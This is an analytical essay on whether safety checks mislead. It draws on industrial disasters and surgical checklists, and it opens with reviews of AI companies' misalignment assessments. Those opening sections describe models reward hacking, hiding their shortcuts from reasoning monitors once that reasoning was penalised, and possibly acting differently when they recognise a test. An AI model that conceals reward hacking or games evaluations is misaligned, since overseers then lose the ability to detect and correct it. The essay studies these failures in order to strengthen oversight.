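When METR assessed the August report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), it asked something close to the first of the two questions. In the report, Anthropic made a chain of claims about misalignment, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

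In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

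METR agreed with the conclusion largely for a reason other than Anthropic's checks, so its agreement doesn't confirm that the checks work. That reason will stop applying as models become more capable. A future report could use the same methods, reach the same rating and read almost identically, but METR's agreement with this report would be little reason to believe the new one.

A weakness in one of Anthropic's reports could also carry over to the next, because the company cites its experience with earlier models as a reason to think that the new ones have no severe hidden misalignment. If that experience consists mostly of results from similar methods, it can miss the same problems. It is better evidence if it includes things the methods didn't produce, such as long and heavy use of the earlier models without serious harm, though that would be weaker evidence about models with new abilities.

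Anthropic acknowledges some of these weaknesses in its report, including that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes and that their behavior might change suddenly as they grow. Because probative blindness is a mismatch between confidence and knowledge, an organization can reduce it by lowering its confidence, even before it has a better test.

METR's review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's feedback. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public could therefore have reasoned correctly from that evidence and still been too confident in the monitoring.

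Better staff or more effort might not fix this. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. Passing is also weaker evidence if a model can recognize a test and behave differently during it. METR (2026) raised this possible weakness in March about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

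Tests of what models can do become less informative once models score near the maximum, because a model slightly above a danger threshold and one far above it could then get the same score. The commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated AI research have saturated in this way. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

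### When models stop mentioning their shortcuts

Google's case shows how a check can lose much of its value while its results appear to improve. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior such as reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut that earns a good score without properly doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

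The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solution features that tend to go with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

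Anyone who read only the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement. If shortcuts increased in proportion to those features of the solutions, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to about 46. This estimate is rough because the features are only indirect signs of a shortcut.

The two silent shares also show how much weaker a clean result became as evidence. Suppose one solution in ten uses a shortcut, so the odds are 1 to 9, and a reviewer notices every shortcut that the model mentions and raises no false alarms. Reasoning with no mention of a shortcut would have lowered the odds to about 1 to 80 at the start of the run, but only to about 1 to 25 by the end. The reviewer would have been equally careful throughout and could not have told from the reasoning alone that anything had changed.

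Google could tell because it also examined the solutions. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The affected run was small and was not part of any model Google released. The effect might be weaker or stronger in a full-sized run. Dragan and Popa cite the affected run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

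The problem may extend beyond Google. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August that its training had also put grading pressure on models' reasoning. If that had a similar effect, reviewers should be less reassured than before when they find nothing suspicious in those models' reasoning.

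## Does attention to small hazards take attention from large ones?

A check that works well can also mislead people if they take it as evidence about a danger it doesn't measure. Two of the oil industry's worst recent accidents happened at workplaces with good records on everyday injuries. Safety specialists distinguish personal safety, which means preventing slips, falls and other accidents that usually hurt one person, from process safety, which means preventing explosions, hazardous releases and other major accidents. Investigators concluded that BP, the oil company involved in both disasters, had concentrated on personal safety and neglected process safety. It's less clear that the attention to personal safety caused the neglect of process safety.

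### Texas City's "best ever" injury rate

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The tower's gauge showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapor, which probably ignited when a nearby truck backfired. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers and injured 180 other people.

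According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries had misled BP about process safety. In July 2004, local managers told a visiting executive that the rate was the "best ever." Staff also reported 48,000 safety observations that year, under a program in which people watched others work and gave feedback on anything unsafe. The program rarely covered process safety.

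Meanwhile, leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. A ruptured pipe caused a $30 million fire in March 2004, and three workers died in two other accidents later that year. Those deaths could hardly affect BP's injury rate, because each counted the same as any other recordable injury.

A BP vice president told investigators that senior executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but held back because personal injury rates had improved. This is the most direct evidence that the injury rate mattered, though it is one person's account, given after the disaster. It describes exactly the mistake that critics of injury rates worry about, and it's hard to see why someone at BP would invent it.

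Bonuses probably mattered too. In 2003 the refinery stopped counting the completion of process safety tasks, such as fixing problems found in audits, toward bonuses. That left the injury rate as the only safety measure in the bonus formula. Staff completed 95% of those tasks in 2002 and 79% in 2004, and the refinery's process safety manager linked the drop to the change in the formula. Money and staff time were also short in those years, so the formula may not explain the whole drop.

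Cost-cutting is the main rival explanation for the disaster. Capital spending at the refinery fell by 84% between 1992 and 2000, mostly before BP took over. Cost targets determined half of the bonus and safety only a tenth. A company under that much pressure to cut costs might have neglected its pipes even if it had not tracked injuries. In that case, the good injury rate would have contributed by making the neglect look acceptable.

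The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety. The panel also found that BP's head office had sent the refineries so many well-intentioned programs that "initiative overload" may have undermined process safety.

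That "may" matters because the panel was instructed not to investigate the causes of the explosion, and it couldn't determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects. It also found serious weaknesses in process safety at all five refineries, although only Texas City had suffered a disaster on this scale. A refinery can evidently have good injury figures and poor process safety for years without an explosion.

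Regulators made a similar mistake. The Chemical Safety Board found that the federal workplace safety agency concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare catastrophes. After the explosion, the safety agency found 301 violations in its most serious class at the refinery.

### A visit to Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, the blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig followed a similar pattern. In 2009, BP's Gulf of Mexico operations recorded no deaths and no injuries that kept a BP employee off work for a day, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). BP's report for that year had lines for overdue equipment inspections and completed assessments of major accident risk, but they contained no numbers.

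Transocean, which owned the rig, required all its staff on board to submit a card every day describing something safe or unsafe that they had seen. Workers got 15 minutes per shift for this, which adds up to 25 hours a day for every 100 workers. Crew members told investigators that the daily quota led to pointless cards that diluted real concerns, and that people at safety meetings talked more about the number of cards than about what was in them. Some hesitated to report colleagues because they had seen people lose their jobs over a card.

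The cards also tended to record dangers that anyone on deck could see, such as a colleague without safety glasses, rather than hidden ones, such as weak cement several kilometers below the seabed. So a large number of cards could give managers a detailed picture of everyday hazards but almost no information about the risk of a blowout.

I doubt the lost time was the main problem. Fifteen minutes is about 2% of a 12-hour shift, and nothing suggests that workers would have spent it checking the well. The more plausible harm is that managers took the cards as evidence of how well the rig was controlling its risks.

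An exercise meant for large hazards can still end up focusing on small ones. In 2004, Transocean assessed the rig's major accident risks and made 27 recommendations, almost all about personal safety and none about blowouts, according to Insurance Journal's *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (2012). Setting aside time for catastrophic risk didn't help much here, because the assessors returned to the hazards they knew best.

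BP and Transocean won 15 federal safety awards, which were judged mainly on personal safety. *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) reports that on March 8, 2010, oil and gas flowed up the well for 33 minutes before anyone noticed, and that BP did nothing about the slow response. This serious near miss, six weeks before the blowout, would not have shown up in an injury rate.

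The best-known illustration is a visit that four senior managers from BP and Transocean made to the Deepwater Horizon rig about seven hours before it exploded, partly to emphasize the importance of safety. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, in *Management Walk-Arounds* (2011), used testimony from the official inquiry to work out what they paid attention to. Equipment World's *Walkarounds make safety management a partnership with crew* summarizes his finding that they looked at fall protection, trip hazards and whether workers wore gloves. They made no serious attempt to find out how the work on the well was going, though all four had worked as drilling engineers or rig managers.

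Hopkins calls what the managers saw "a biased sample," in a passage quoted in The Australian Pipeliner's *Keynote speech to put safety on the agenda*. He thinks they looked at the wrong details, though he doesn't object to managers looking at details in general. He argues that if they had focused on the well, they would almost certainly have recognized the warning signs and stopped the work.

"Almost certainly" seems too strong. Experienced drillers on the rig's own crew explained away the abnormal pressure readings, and the visitors might have accepted that explanation too, especially from colleagues they trusted. But the visitors never asked about the readings, so they had no chance to question them.

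### Fewer cuts, same number of deaths

Many companies focus on small injuries because they believe this also prevents large disasters. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top, which makes it easy to assume that reducing the accidents at the bottom will also reduce those at the top.

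Fewer minor accidents will mean fewer major ones only if both have the same causes. Suppose a group of building sites has 1,000 minor injuries and two deaths a year. Slips and cuts cause 900 of the injuries but only 0.1 deaths a year on average. High-energy hazards, such as falls from height and collapsing trenches, cause the other 100 injuries and 1.9 deaths.

| | Minor injuries a year | Deaths a year |
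|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| After halving slips and cuts | 550 | 1.95 |
| After halving high-energy hazards | 950 | 1.05 |

In a hypothetical workplace, a manager who halves slips and cuts reduces injuries by 45% but deaths by only 2.5%. A manager who halves high-energy hazards reduces injuries by only 5% but prevents nearly half of the deaths. If the company pays bonuses for low injury rates, the first manager will earn more. So an accident triangle can describe a year's accidents accurately and still be a poor guide to preventing deaths.

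Comparisons within industries give the triangle little support. *Accidents and fatal accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) reported that fatal and nonfatal accident rates in Finnish construction tended to move in opposite directions. *Passenger mortality risk estimates provide perspectives about flight safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) found that US airlines with more nonfatal incidents did not have a higher risk of passenger deaths and, if anything, had a lower one.

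These studies are fairly good evidence that recorded minor accidents are a poor predictor of deaths, but weak evidence about why. They don't show that minor accidents protect people. An airline that encourages its staff to report problems will have more incidents on record and may also be safer. At Texas City, a plan from March 2005 included a warning that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences," so its good record may have been partly due to unreported incidents. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one accident can change an airline's ranking.

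Construction as a whole has a similar problem. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues report in *Safety clutter* (2026) that the rate of serious injuries and deaths in North American construction has stopped falling despite decades of investment in safety management. They cite research that traces most of these accidents to missing or ignored work plans and to missing or inadequate protection against high-energy hazards. That fits the idea that the hazards that kill people often differ from those that usually injure them. But the plateau doesn't prove that safety management achieves nothing, because deaths might have risen without it.

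The triangle is more useful when it counts small and large versions of the same accident. Before the Texas City explosion, the same vent system had released flammable material eight times, and only two of those releases led to a safety investigation. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of its gauge. Reducing the number of these events would plausibly have made the explosion less likely, though it would not have lowered the injury rate.

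The same distinction probably applies to AI. Fewer rude answers from a chatbot are little evidence about whether it could help someone build a weapon, but a minor escape from a test environment is a real warning about worse ones.

### When safety work becomes clutter

Work on small hazards takes time, and some of it is safety clutter, which doesn't make operations safer. Rae and others introduced the term in a 2018 paper. According to Raheemy and colleagues' summary of that paper, clutter builds up in three ways. Duplication is doing several activities that serve the same purpose. Generalization is applying a rule where it doesn't belong, such as making office staff follow a procedure designed for high-risk fieldwork. Over-specification is adding so much detail that a simple precaution becomes a bureaucratic burden.

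Clutter tends to grow because adding a safety task is easier than removing one. An accident creates pressure to add tasks, but organizations rarely have an equally good occasion to consider which ones to remove. A manager who removes a form also risks blame if an accident follows, even if the form had nothing to do with it.

Raheemy and colleagues studied clutter in practice by holding three day-long focus groups with 29 construction safety experts. One researcher also spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites, following crews through entire shifts. One worker described three meetings that began at 6:25 in the morning and delayed the job until 9:25. Another participant described a work permit that needed four signatures, although only one of the signing departments had relevant oversight. A third received a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read, and thought people kept writing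 them because management wanted the numbers.

The researchers sorted such complaints into 11 types of clutter in four families. Excessive clutter is too complicated, too frequent or repetitive. Irrelevant clutter reaches the wrong people, happens at the wrong time or place, or produces information that nobody uses. Inaccessible clutter contains something useful that people can't easily find or notice. The researchers call these three families "conditional" because a better design could make the activity worthwhile. The fourth family, which they call "pure clutter," consists of invalid practices that rest on a false assumption or no longer fit the work. One of their examples is using a company's overall injury rate to measure its risk of deaths.

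These labels apply to the individual parts of an activity, so a near-miss system could be valuable even if half of its reporting form is useless. Judging each part separately avoids the choice between keeping everything because it is called safety and cutting everything that feels bureaucratic.

However, the study doesn't show how much harm clutter causes. Raheemy and colleagues say that more evidence is needed to establish a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries or deaths, and they didn't test whether removing clutter prevents any. They relied on practitioners' opinions about which work was useful. The focus groups drew on members of an industry research alliance, who may have been unusually interested in the subject.

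People's opinions of a safety check are especially unreliable when the danger is rare. If a check catches something on one job in a thousand, it will seem pointless on the other 999. Most workers might go years without seeing it help, and they could honestly call it clutter. The complaints about unread reports and about four signatures from people who don't understand the work are more convincing, because a person can verify them without waiting for a disaster.

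A smaller Australian study, *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025), reached similar conclusions from interviews with 18 people from construction companies, clients, regulators, unions and other groups. A union representative complained of 32-page descriptions of how to do a job safely. An employers' representative said such documents could run to 60 or 90 pages and nobody read them, so companies had added a short card on which workers assess the risks again. One contractor dealt with four or five outside auditors a year, who disagreed about what its safety system should contain.

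If workers don't read the long document, the short card may well be more useful. But the company now pays for both, and a worker who knows that one is a formality may treat the other as a formality too. Lim and colleagues warn that nobody has properly tested what happens when companies remove supposed clutter. Some of it may protect people in ways that the workers doing it can't see.

### Is there a finite pool of worry?

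Small and large hazards might compete for worry, as well as for time, money and a place in managers' reports. Psychologists call this idea the finite pool of worry. People can worry only so much, the theory goes, so when they become more worried about one threat, they become less worried about others. If so, an engineer who spends all week worrying about minor privacy violations might have little worry left for catastrophe, even with plenty of time to think about it.

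COVID-19 suddenly occupied almost everyone, which let researchers test whether a new threat takes attention from an existing one. Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses*, compared people's responses to the virus with their responses to climate change. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell. But people who worried more about the virus tended, if anything, to worry more about the climate too.

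This makes sense if worry and attention are different things. Someone can talk and read less about climate change for a few months and still consider it just as serious. But these were correlations during an extraordinary period, and anxious people may worry more about everything, which could hide some competition between worries within each person.

Experiments can get around this problem. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested critics' common complaint that talk of AI destroying humanity draws concern away from present problems such as bias. Across three online experiments with 10,800 participants, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present harms or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned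 about present harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the finite pool of worry, because the researchers assigned the headlines at random and used a large sample. It's less informative about safety rituals. Reading a few headlines takes minutes, while an employee may handle minor hazards for years. The researchers also tested whether attention to large risks reduces attention to small ones, which is the reverse of the question here. And survey respondents can say that both risks matter without having to choose which one to spend their time on.

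A small precaution might make people feel they have done enough, as in moral licensing, where people who have just done something good feel freer to behave badly. Blanken and colleagues (2015) found an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*. But published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, and the same researchers had earlier failed three times to replicate a well-known experiment. When Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for publication bias in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, some of their estimates were close to zero. I wouldn't rely on moral licensing to explain why a company neglects its largest risks.

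Single-action bias is closer to the question. The psychologist Elke Weber described it after studying American farmers in the 1990s. Farmers who worried about climate change tended to change how they farmed or priced their crops, or to support government action, but rarely did more than one of these. The first step may have relieved their worry, but it may also have dealt with as much of the problem as they could afford to, and a survey can't easily distinguish the two. Later research on whether one environmentally friendly act discourages others has found mixed and mostly small effects.

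### Plenty of fear, not enough money

Evidence from Texas City suggests that attention to small hazards does not use up people's capacity to worry about catastrophe. A few months before the explosion, BP commissioned a survey there, for which consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Despite 48,000 safety observations in a year, the consultants found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents," according to the Chemical Safety Board. They said they had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. Workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about major accidents.

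This contrasts with the Baker panel's warning that when years pass without an accident, people "can forget to be afraid." Some at BP may well have forgotten, but many workers and some managers in Texas City had not. In February 2005 the site's health and safety manager wrote of being "on the verge of something bigger happening." A business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

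The refinery lacked money and time for repairs, and more worry among the operators would not have paid for a new vent system. In late 2004, BP's leadership asked for another 25% budget cut, and the refinery's manager got less than half of it reversed. Before the fatal startup, managers knew that the tower's level gauge and two other pieces of equipment were faulty, but nobody repaired them.

Small and large hazards therefore compete for hours and budgets, though they may not compete for concern. An inspector can't examine a pipe and sit in a meeting about gloves at the same time, and a dollar spent on one isn't available for the other. But dropping small safety practices helps control large hazards only if someone redirects the time and money to them. When the Texas City refinery cut its costs by almost a quarter in 1999, it cut safety committee meetings and fire drills, but it also cut maintenance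 and inspection staff, and the savings did not go to process safety.

The two kinds of competition also call for different remedies. If concern were scarce, a company could protect concern about major hazards by talking less about minor ones. If hours and budgets are scarce, talking less won't help unless the company also reserves staff and money for major hazards and measures those hazards separately. For AI companies, the most relevant evidence would be how safety staff divide their time between common harms and catastrophic ones. A survey showing that they still worry about catastrophe would not settle the question, because the workers at Texas City could have said the same.

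## When do frequent, easy safety practices make people safer?

The best evidence that an easy, repeated safety practice can prevent serious harm comes from surgery. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist that surgical teams go through aloud at three points in every operation. Before anesthesia, staff confirm details such as the patient's identity and allergies. Just before the first cut, the whole team stops for a "time-out" to introduce themselves, confirm the operation and discuss what could go wrong. At the "sign-out," before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no needles or sponges are missing.

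### Eight hospitals on five continents

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients with a major complication, such as pneumonia or severe bleeding, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, or from about 60 deaths to about 30.

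Much of the improvement may have come from giving antibiotics on time. The share of patients who got them at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, and surgical wound infections fell from 6.2% to 3.4%. Complications fell by 4 percentage points, and fewer infections could account for up to 2.8 of those points. Three hospitals had to change where staff gave the antibiotics because delays were common on the wards. A change like that can keep protecting patients even if staff later stop listening to the checklist.

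The biggest gains came at a hospital in a lower-income country, where complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. Before the checklist, its staff gave antibiotics on time to 30% of patients and never completed a sponge count. With it, they gave antibiotics on time to 96% of patients and completed sponge counts for 92%. At the other hospitals combined, the complication rate fell from about 10% to 7%.

At one hospital in a high-income country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% after it adopted the checklist, even though 94% of patients had received all six of the tracked safety steps both before and after. The introductions and briefings, which the researchers couldn't measure, may explain the drop. But staff also knew they were part of a study, which may have made them more careful. Haynes and colleagues found that complications fell whether or not an observer was in the room, but this only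 partly rules out that explanation, because staff knew about the project either way. Before the checklist arrived, the researchers had also told each hospital's project leader where the hospital's care fell short, and that feedback could have helped by itself.

### A hundred hospitals in Ontario

A much larger test followed in Ontario, Canada, where from July 2010 the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the months before adoption with about 106,000 in the months after. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

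The checklist may still have reduced deaths. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 20% to an increase of about 3%. A 20% reduction would save one life in about 700 operations, which would easily justify a few minutes' work. But the interval clearly excludes a reduction close to the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals. The interval for complications excludes a reduction of more than about 10%.

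### A randomized trial in Norway

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, used a stronger design, a stepped-wedge trial. Five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist a few weeks apart, in random order. The staggered starts let the researchers partly separate the checklist's effect from any general improvement over the ten-month study.

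Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where the team used all three parts of the checklist. That comparison leaves out 820 operations in which the team skipped some or all of it, and teams may be most likely to skip a checklist when an operation is urgent or difficult. With those operations included, the complication rate was 12.4%, still a large improvement. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this could easily have been chance.

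Randomizing only five groups doesn't balance them well. Orthopedic operations made up 33% of the total before the checklist and 55% of the operations that used it in full, and orthopedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and lung patients. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, urgency and timing, the odds of a complication were still almost twice as high without the checklist. But they didn't estimate how similar results were within each specialty, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than they reported.

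| Study | Design | Complications | Deaths | Full or reported use of the checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, 8 hospitals | 11.0% to 7.0% | 1.5% to 0.8% | Not measured for the whole list |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 3.86% to 3.82% | 0.71% to 0.65% | 98% or more |
| Haugen and colleagues | Randomized order, 5 specialties | 19.9% to 12.4% | 1.6% to 1.0% | 73% |

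### Why Ontario saw so little change

Many defenders of the checklist think Ontario's hospitals used it badly. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted the hospitals' figures in an editorial described in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The table gives some reason to agree with him. The hospitals that reported nearly perfect use saw almost no benefit, while the Norwegian patients did much better even though nurses recorded full use in only 73% of operations.

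Interviews with 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anesthetists, a third of them in Ontario, also support this explanation. In *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014), several participants said staff marked the checklist as complete when it wasn't. An Ontario surgeon said nurses did this because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Staff elsewhere in Canada said their hospitals had introduced the checklist by memo or letter. The researchers had invited more than 900 people, so those who agreed to talk may have been unusually dissatisfied.

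Poor use of the checklist is a plausible explanation, but a defender could use it to dismiss any disappointing result. Some critics of the Ontario study say the hospitals gave no formal training, yet 97 of the 101 ran an educational program or made some other special effort. Showing that patients do better when the team completes the list is not enough to confirm the explanation either. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were complete. They think much of the poor result for the other patients reflects which operations had incomplete lists. A fair test would measure how well each hospital uses the list before anyone knows the outcomes.

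Another possibility is that the early studies exaggerated the benefit. Thousands of hospitals adopted the checklist, so many would have improved by chance, and those hospitals had more reason to publish. Later results are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* reviews 25 studies, including one of about 45,600 patients in 28 European countries that found no clear relationship between patterns of checklist use and death rates within individual countries. But weak early studies can't be the whole explanation, because the Norwegian trial had a better design and still found far fewer complications.

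Ontario may also have had less room to improve. About 61% of its patients had day surgery, and a fifth of the operations were on eyes. But the study covered more than 200,000 operations, which should have been enough to detect a large percentage reduction even from a low starting rate. So this explanation works only if Ontario's hospitals had already fixed most of the problems that the checklist addresses, such as late antibiotics. The study didn't measure whether they had. It also relied on administrative records, which can miss complications, though they rarely miss deaths.

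The answer is probably a combination of all three. The checklist probably reduces complications when it leads teams to fix specific lapses in care, but a requirement to report its use probably adds little. The evidence that the checklist prevents deaths is weaker. The Ontario result is the more relevant warning for AI companies, because a regulator can easily require them to report that they completed a check.

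### Measuring checklist fatigue

*CORESS Feedback*, a collection of anonymous incident reports from surgery, uses the term "checklist fatigue" in one case for going through a checklist without really checking. In another case, a four-year-old girl needed an operation on a hernia at her navel. She was upset, so a trainee surgeon drew a smiley face to mark the site, but put it higher on her abdomen than the hernia. Nobody inspected the mark at check-in, and the team held the time-out before the surgeon had scrubbed in. The trainee then cut where the face was. A senior surgeon noticed the mistake and did the correct operation.

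Cases like this don't show how common the problem is, but researchers can measure that by comparing what staff record with what they do. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, using video and sound recordings of 45 operations at a Danish hospital. Staff completed 89% of the checklist items according to the medical records, but 47% according to the recordings.

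| Checklist item | In the records | On the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the patient's identity at the time-out | 100% | 100% |
| Surgeon reviews possible critical events | 91% | 69% |
| Anesthesia staff review possible critical events | 89% | 22% |
| Discuss whether the patient needs antibiotics | 69% | 11% |
| Introduce the team | 96% | 7% |

The gap overstates how much safety work the team skipped. The researchers credited an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time. Staff had checked the anesthesia machine, for example, but usually without announcing it. They also counted the sponges in every operation, but usually too early to qualify as part of the sign-out. Still, some of the records were wrong. The team held no sign-out in nine of the 45 operations, yet the records showed one in all but three.

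Larger studies also find a gap between starting the checklist and using it properly. *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 26 studies, reports that teams started the checklist in more than 90% of operations but performed the sign-out in fewer than half. In a project described by the US health research agency AHRQ (2024), observers saw teams perform at least 80% of the items in only about half of operations. Teams did better when they worked well together and the surgeon supported the checklist.

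Attention can lapse even when the paperwork is complete. In *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals*, staff at British hospitals filled in every form the researchers saw, but often carried on with other tasks during the time-out. At a hospital in a low-income country, a nurse filled in the checklist while speaking to almost nobody.

None of this shows fatigue, because a team may have used the list badly from its first day. Fatigue would mean that the same teams complete fewer items, or pay less attention, the longer they use the list. The major studies of patients' outcomes provide little evidence about this because they covered short periods. Haynes and colleagues began collecting data in the first week of use, and Urbach and colleagues looked at the period from three to six months after adoption. Gillespie and Marshall (2015), in *Implementation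 of safety checklists in surgery*, reviewed 35 studies and found follow-up periods of only one to twelve months. The checklist's benefits could therefore fade after a few years of daily use without these studies detecting it.

Some evidence suggests that years of repetition don't make everyone stop paying attention. *Using OR Black Box Technology to Determine Quality Improvement Outcomes* (2024) reports on recordings of 1,993 time-outs, made more than a decade after the checklist was introduced. Teams held the time-out in 99.9% of cases and scored 73% for its quality and 90% for engagement. They did far better than teams in the Danish operations, who covered 47% of the time-out items. Poor performance is therefore not inevitable, although we can't tell how either hospital's staff performed when the list was new.

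Teams can also improve after years of using a checklist poorly. OR Manager's *Aviation-style, large-screen computerized checklist operated by anesthesia provider improves performance* (2020) describes a hospital study in which teams completed every checklist item in 2.1% of 671 operations. After the hospital put the checklist on a large central screen and had the anesthesia provider operate it, teams completed every item in 86.3% of 547 operations. Some of the improvement may be due to novelty and could fade as people get used to the screen. The evidence would be more convincing if the rate stayed high for several years and patients also did better.

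### Can a routine free people to notice the unusual?

Another argument for routines is that they save attention. A surgical team that always counts sponges the same way doesn't have to decide each time who will count them or when, so it can think about whatever is different about the current patient. On this view, people notice unusual things more easily when they can do the ordinary steps automatically.

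The surgical checklist goes further because some items require staff to report what is unusual about the operation. The surgeon has to describe any critical or unexpected steps, and the anesthesia staff have to raise any concerns about that particular patient. The team answers these questions at a fixed time, but the answers should differ between operations. Someone could answer "no concerns" without thinking, but the team at least has a regular opportunity to discuss a danger that only one member has noticed.

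Haugen and colleagues found some support for this in a related study. Norwegian teams said they could handle complex situations better with the checklist, but the researchers didn't find the general improvement in safety culture they had expected. The teams' opinion is weak evidence, because people who like a tool may overestimate how much it helps them. A better test would be to create an unexpected problem and check whether teams that had just used the list noticed it sooner.

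The recordings in Denmark suggest where the argument can fail. Teams always confirmed the patient's identity at the time-out, but the anesthesia staff reviewed possible critical events in only 22% of operations. The median time-out lasted about 40 seconds for eight items, which leaves little time to discuss anything unexpected. If a team rushes through the familiar items and skips the discussion, the routine saves time without directing attention to unusual dangers.

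Even so, the checklist doesn't seem to take much time from other work. In Norway, neither the length of operations nor the total time in the operating room changed significantly. So the complaint that small safety practices crowd out more important ones is much weaker for the checklist than for the three-hour morning meetings on building sites.

### Practice for emergencies

A checklist mainly helps people carry out steps they need in ordinary operations, while an emergency drill lets them practice actions they almost never need, such as evacuating a building or shutting down a system during an attack. Few people face enough real emergencies to learn from, so a drill can provide experience that ordinary work doesn't.

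Surgery offers some indirect evidence that team practice matters. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the original eight-hospital study, the studies that found large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a longer set of checklists covering the patient's whole stay. This fits the idea that people need to rehearse speaking up and working together. But the hospitals that provided such training may also have been more committed to safety in other ways, and most of these studies concern ordinary operations rather than rare emergencies.

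A drill can also become a ritual that people perform smoothly but learn little from. If staff know the date, the scenario and the right answer, a good performance mostly shows that they can follow a script. The real emergency may be one they never rehearsed, as at Three Mile Island. To find out whether a drill builds a more general skill, an organization has to change something important without warning, such as the cause of the emergency or who is available to respond. It then has to compare people who have trained with people who haven't.

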